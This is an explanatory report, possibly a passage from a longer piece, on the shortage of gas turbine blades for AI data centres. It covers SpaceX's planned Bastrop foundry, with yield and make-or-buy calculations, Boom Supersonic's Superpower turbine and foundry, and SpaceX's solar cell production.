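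Small losses at each step multiply. If 96.5% of parts pass each of the eight steps, the foundry ends up with

0.965⁸ ≈ 75% good blades.

Nigel Chiang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expects that a new production line could scrap more than half its parts for a long time, according to iDNES.cz's *Musk chce vstoupit do plynové energetiky. SpaceX má vyrábět díly pro turbíny* (2026), a Czech account of a Wall Street Journal article. Losses that large can build up without any one step going badly wrong. If 89% of parts pass each of eight steps, only about 40% pass them all.

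### SpaceX's planned foundry in Texas

In February 2026 Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make turbine blades and vanes themselves. Between March and June, SpaceX bought about 830 acres near Bastrop, 48 km east of Austin, next to its factory for Starlink satellite internet equipment. The company advertised for a senior operations engineer to lead the "construction, buildout, and operational ramp-up" of a foundry for blades and vanes, according to *SpaceX's Turbine Blade Problem*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor.

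The land alone is weak evidence for the foundry, because SpaceX was building another large plant in Bastrop at the same time. In May, The Real Deal's *SpaceX well into building out 1M sf Bastrop solar cell factory* (2026) described a 1.1-million-square-foot solar cell plant. The job advertisement is better evidence, because it names the foundry and includes building it in the job. It also suggests that construction was still to come when SpaceX published it.

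SpaceX held its August earnings call at its Bastrop site, and the executives did not mention the foundry in their prepared remarks, according to the company's transcript (SpaceX, 2026). Later that month, in *SpaceX Lays Groundwork For Turbine-Blade Factory to Solve Data Center Power Crunch*, Vaughan pieced the plan together from clues. Musk confirmed it on X on 29 August, writing that casting blades and vanes was the limiting factor for gas turbines and that doing it in-house could bring turbines online sooner "by up to 18 months". He gave no calculation, and Manufacturing Today's *Why SpaceX is moving into gas turbine manufacturing* noted that nobody had independently proven the claim.

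Howmet's shares fell by more than 7% on the next trading day, before any effects could be measured. Doncasters' shares also fell, and the company has more to lose because gas turbine parts bring in about 40% of its revenue, compared with about 11% of Howmet's.

The best argument that SpaceX can do this comes from its Raptor rocket engines, which use turbines to drive their fuel pumps. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote in August that castings for those pumps use the same alloys and furnaces as the blades and vanes of power turbines. One foundry could serve both businesses and spread its fixed costs over more parts. SpaceX already makes a large share of Raptor's components itself, so it has people who understand how castings behave under extreme stress.

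Rocket experience is less useful for making parts that last. A Raptor engine runs for minutes on each flight, so even 1,000 flights of eight minutes each would put only about 133 hours on its blades. A turbine at an off-grid data centre exceeds that in its first week. Creep and corrosion build up over thousands of hours, so a blade that is good enough for a rocket could still fail early in a power plant. Basenor reports that SpaceX spent years on one failure mode in its turbine blades, which shows persistence but also how long such problems take to solve.

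In early September, SpaceX had not published a completion date for the foundry, and its environmental filings with the state were still pending. The news from Bastrop since then has been about solar cells. By early December, SpaceX had not announced that the foundry had received its furnaces or cast a blade. Tom's Hardware had reported prematurely in an August headline that the company was already starting to make blades.

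### The doubts about the schedule

Building foundry production from nothing would take at least four years, according to a Wall Street Journal article relayed by iDNES.cz. Jefferies concluded from industry checks that SpaceX's turbine products could be four years away. These estimates may not be independent, because there are few people in the industry to ask, and some of them work for the foundries that SpaceX would compete with.

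Chiang's account of the delays is more useful because readers can check each step. Specialised vacuum furnaces take more than two years to arrive, and training the staff takes months more. A furnace ordered on the day Musk confirmed the plan would therefore arrive after August 2028, and the first good blades would probably come in 2029. Learning to make good blades consistently would take up the rest of the four years.

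SpaceX could beat that schedule if it ordered furnaces early in 2026, or if it can use the ones it already owns for Raptor parts. It has not disclosed whether either is true, and a copy of the furnace order would be better evidence than another forecast.

The know-how to cast turbine blades may take longer to acquire than the furnaces. Each blade needs its own wax pattern and ceramic core, and casting destroys both. A competitor that cuts open a finished blade can measure the internal channels but cannot tell how the foundry made the core, supported it in the mould or controlled the cooling. Established firms keep those details secret. SpaceX can hire people who know them, but trade-secret law limits what they may bring with them.

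iDNES.cz also gives a reply to the worry about scrap. A company that makes parts mainly for itself can put up with a low yield at first, because it has no customers to lose and does not have to match a competitor's price. Morgan Stanley does not expect SpaceX to become a significant supplier to others. The reply is sound on cost, but scrap also uses up furnace time, and a company short of blades has little of that to spare.

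### Whose turbine the blades would fit

A blade fits one model of turbine, because its root has to match the disc, its shape has to match the rows before and after it, and its cooling channels have to match the air supply. SpaceX has not said which turbine it would cast blades for, and it has not announced a power turbine of its own. It has three possible routes, which differ in how likely they are to save time.

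It could cast blades for a turbine maker such as GE Vernova, which would supply the drawings and put the parts into new machines. This option best fits Musk's claim about bringing new turbines online. It would require the maker's consent and a long test programme, and it would work only if the maker could assemble more turbines once it had more blades. Turbine makers are expanding slowly, so assembly capacity might become the limit as soon as there were enough blades.

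The second route is to make replacement parts for turbines it already owns, without the maker's help. This keeps existing capacity running but adds none. Independent firms already make such parts for some older industrial turbines, and a turbine on the ground does not need the approvals that an aircraft engine does. The Wall Street Journal's article lists shorter waits for spares as one benefit of the foundry. A turbine commonly needs its hot section overhauled after about 25,000 hours, so turbines that start in early 2027 and run nonstop would need new hot-section parts around the end of 2029. A foundry could supply them if it produced good blades by late 2028, but not if it took until late 2030.

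The third is to design a whole turbine, which would take years beyond the foundry itself.

Turbine makers usually sell long service contracts with their machines, and an owner that installs blades from another source risks losing that coverage. The danger is serious because a blade that breaks loose at full speed can wreck the rows of blades behind it. SpaceX could bear the risk itself, since a 40 MW turbine costs about $74 million at $1,850 per kW and the company had $51 billion of net cash at the end of September. A smaller developer that borrowed to build its plant would probably have to satisfy its lenders and insurers before installing such blades.

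### Working out whether to make or buy

A foundry saves time only if the blades are what holds up the turbine:

saving = date bought blades arrive − the later of (the foundry's first good blades, the date all other parts are ready)

The result can't be negative for a company that keeps its order with an outside supplier, because it can always use the blades it bought.

Suppose a developer decides to build a foundry in September 2026 and orders turbines the same month. Outside foundries can deliver the blades in month 48, September 2030, consistent with reports that they are full until 2029 or 2030. All the other parts, from the casing to the generator, are ready in month 30. The main assumption is the month in the "other parts" column, which changes once in the table.

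| Case | Foundry's first good blades | Other parts ready | Bought blades arrive | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year build | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 48 | 18 months |
| Two-year build, then a year of testing | Month 36 | Month 30 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| Four-year build | Month 48 | Month 30 | Month 48 | None |
| Two-year build, other parts late | Month 24 | Month 42 | Month 48 | 6 months |

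The assumptions in the first row give exactly Musk's 18 months. For his figure to hold, the foundry has to produce good blades within two and a half years, the other parts have to be ready 18 months before bought blades would arrive, and nobody can insist on a long test. The last row allows for delays in getting other parts, since a turbine that has its blades could still have to wait for its transformer.

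On the four-year schedule, the foundry would be too late for turbines ordered today, but it could help with later ones. For a turbine ordered in September 2028, with the same gaps, the other parts would be ready in March 2031 and bought blades would arrive in September 2032. The foundry would have produced its first good blades in September 2030, so it would again save 18 months. Building a slow foundry is therefore a bet that the shortage will still exist in the 2030s. The shortage could end sooner if the established foundries expand or demand for AI falls.

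Neither schedule helps with SpaceX's immediate plans. According to Hargreaves Lansdown, the company expects to have about 3 GW of data centre capacity by the end of 2026 and to add another 10 GW in 2027. It will have to power all of this capacity with turbines whose blades are made by other companies.

A developer that gives up its turbine order because it trusts its own foundry is no longer protected if the foundry is late. If the foundry then takes five years, the turbines arrive a year later than they would have under the original order.

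The cost of scrap is easier to work out. Suppose a 40 MW turbine needs 300 cast blades and vanes, and each casting costs $4,000 whether or not it passes inspection. These are round numbers for illustration, since foundries do not publish theirs. Suppose also that the foundry has enough furnaces to pour 30,000 castings a year, and a site needs 1.5 MW of generators for each megawatt of IT power.

| | 40% yield | 75% yield |
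|---|---|---|
| Castings poured per turbine | 750 | 400 |
| Casting cost per turbine | $3.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Turbines supplied a year | 40 | 75 |
| Generating capacity a year | 1.6 GW | 3.0 GW |
| IT power it could support | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |

The lower yield adds $1.4 million to the cost of a turbine that sells for about $74 million. At the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX, the 27 MW of computing that the turbine supports brings in $1.4 million in about 14 hours. If each casting cost ten times as much, the added cost would equal about six days' rent.

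Yield matters much more for output than for cost. At a 40% yield, the same furnaces support a little over half as much computing, and the foundry cannot quickly make up the difference by buying more furnaces because they take more than two years to arrive. A company can afford low yields on its own parts, but they still limit how many turbines it can supply in time. A foundry that opens after two years but needs two more to reach a good yield would deliver only some of the benefit shown in the first row of the timetable, and only for some of the turbines.

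The foundry would also be affordable. SpaceX has not published a budget, so this estimate assumes $1 billion. One gigawatt of turbines supports about 667 MW of IT power, which rents for about $1.8 billion a month at Anthropic's price, or roughly $1.4 billion after paying for the chips, building and electricity. Getting that gigawatt one month earlier would therefore cover the cost of the foundry. In a calmer market, where a cloud company might earn $11 billion per gigawatt a year, the net gain would be about $0.17 billion a month, and the gigawatt would have to arrive about six months earlier to cover the cost. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in August that its new spending on computing was paying back in less than a year.

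The decision therefore depends on the date and on whether a turbine maker will accept the parts. Making them in-house is a poor investment for most developers, because they have no castings business to share the furnaces and would start without staff who know the process. They could instead pay an established foundry to add furnaces in return for part of the output. The wait for furnaces would be the same, but the foundry's experienced staff would probably reach a good yield sooner, and turbine makers already accept its blades.

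### Boom Supersonic: starting with the turbine

Boom Supersonic, a Denver company developing a supersonic airliner called Overture, responded to the shortage by designing a whole turbine first, and then decided to cast the blades. It had started on its own jet engine, Symphony, in 2022 after its partner Rolls-Royce pulled out. In Boom's *AI needs more power than the grid can deliver*, founder Blake Scholl recounts that he asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether power was a constraint, and Altman confirmed that it was a major one. Boom's engineers already had the outline of a power turbine based on Symphony.

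The result is Superpower, a 42 MW gas turbine. Boom Supersonic (2025) announced it in December 2025 with $300 million of new funding and an order from Crusoe for 29 machines, or 1.21 GW. The order was worth $1.25 billion:

$1.25 billion ÷ 1,218 MW ≈ $1,030 per kW.

Established aeroderivative turbines cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kW at the time. Part of the price difference comes from scope, because Boom was to supply the turbines, generators, controls and maintenance, while customers handled pollution controls, connections and permits, according to Particle News' *Boom Supersonic pivots to 42MW AI power turbines*. The rest is probably because Boom's turbine was new and untested.

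Crusoe had other suppliers, having signed a deal with GE Vernova five months before the Boom order (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2025). In September 2026 it dropped Boom. Scholl said turbines were no longer part of Crusoe's near-term mix of primary power, according to Cadena 3's *Crusoe abandona un plan de $1.25B para usar turbinas Boom*, which relays a TechCrunch report. That does not fit well with Crusoe's statement to TechCrunch that it would keep using turbines, "just not Boom's", or with the turbine plant it is building for Microsoft's campus in Abilene. A simpler reading is that Crusoe no longer wanted to depend on a machine that did not yet exist, though neither company has said so.

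Boom has made technical progress, but its testing is at an early stage. On 21 November it fired the engine's core, which compresses the air, burns the fuel and drives the compressor, for the first time. The core reached 6,500 revolutions per minute on the second attempt, in a deliberately short run. Scholl said the team had put the odds of success below 50%. Boom still has to finish testing the core and then test the integrated engine before production, according to AVweb's *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*.

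In December 2025 Boom expected its first complete turbine in late 2026. It now expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), and still plans to make its first deliveries around then, which leaves little time to fix any problems found in testing. Boom says unnamed customers will get about 250 MW, or six turbines, in 2027. It has kept its targets of 1 GW in 2028 and 2 GW in 2029, but the October announcement did not repeat an earlier target of 4 GW by 2030.

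Boom Supersonic (2026) also announced in October that it was spending $150 million on a factory in Centennial, Colorado, with its own single-crystal foundry. The factory is to make about 85% of the turbine by mass, starting from raw materials. "When we bet on suppliers, we tend to be disappointed," Scholl told reporters. Boom says the foundry will need no tooling, so it will presumably print the ceramic moulds and cores instead of shaping wax in metal dies. That would remove the wait for dies and speed up design changes. The metal would still have to freeze as one crystal around a fragile core, so most causes of scrap would remain.

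Boom expects its first single-crystal parts in 2027. If it delivers blades that pass long tests by then, the four-year estimates for SpaceX will look too long. But "first parts" could mean a few trial castings, and six turbines with 300 parts each would need 1,800 usable ones.

Boom would put its blades into its own turbine and warrant them itself, which answers the question still open at Bastrop. A customer would still have to decide how far to trust a warranty from a start-up that needs its turbine profits to pay for an airliner. Boom also does not make everything itself, and it ordered 25 generators from Baker Hughes to go with the turbines meant for Crusoe (Baker Hughes, 2026). Unless Boom has changed that order, it has four times as many generators coming as turbines promised for 2027.

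For a developer that needs power in 2028, a turbine from Boom could be worth ordering even if it came two years late, because a turbine newly ordered from the large makers would also arrive in 2030 or later. The risk is in building a site that has no other source of power.

### Making solar panels

Musk says SpaceX and Tesla are each working towards factories that can make 100 GW of solar equipment a year. Their combined capacity would be more than seven times the 27.2 GW of large solar plants that the United States added in 2025. He still expects gas to be necessary for several years.

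The first SpaceX cells are for Starmind, a planned fleet of satellites that would run AI computing in orbit, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Secures Singulus Deal To Scale Starmind Space Data Center Satellites* (2026). In November 2026 SpaceX ordered a complete cell production line from the German firm Singulus for more than €60 million, with delivery due in the first half of 2027. Singulus plans to deliver several more lines. SpaceX hopes to start launching the satellites in the second half of 2027. If they work, they would need no turbines, but they would not increase the power supply in Memphis.

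For solar power on the ground, panels are easier to supply than batteries and land. At 25% average output, 100 GW of panels would supply a steady 25 GW, enough for about 21 GW of IT power. Running through the night would take about 400 GWh of batteries, using the earlier ratio of four hours of storage per unit of panel capacity. Tesla installed about 47 GWh of batteries in all of 2025. At roughly six acres per megawatt, the 4 GW of panels needed for a steady 1 GW load would cover 24,000 acres, or 37 square miles.

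The make-or-buy rule gives a different result for solar panels than for blades. Many suppliers mass-produce panels, so buyers don't face a queue of several years, and a developer would save little time by making its own. It might still do so because of price, to avoid US tariffs on imported panels, or to get cells that suit satellites. SpaceX also took less risk than it plans to take with blades, because it bought a turnkey line from a company that already makes such lines and that it had funded since March.

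### Who makes equipment and who buys it

Among the large AI developers, only SpaceX has announced plans to make generating equipment or parts for it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon buy or rent the equipment, or contract with firms that run it. Anthropic bought its own generators in September, but it depends on Caterpillar to build them.

SpaceX also still buys its turbines from outside makers and its batteries from Tesla, a separate company that Musk also runs. Buying APR Energy gave it more machines but no way to make new ones. By early December 2026, SpaceX had not shown that it could cast a turbine blade for a power plant.
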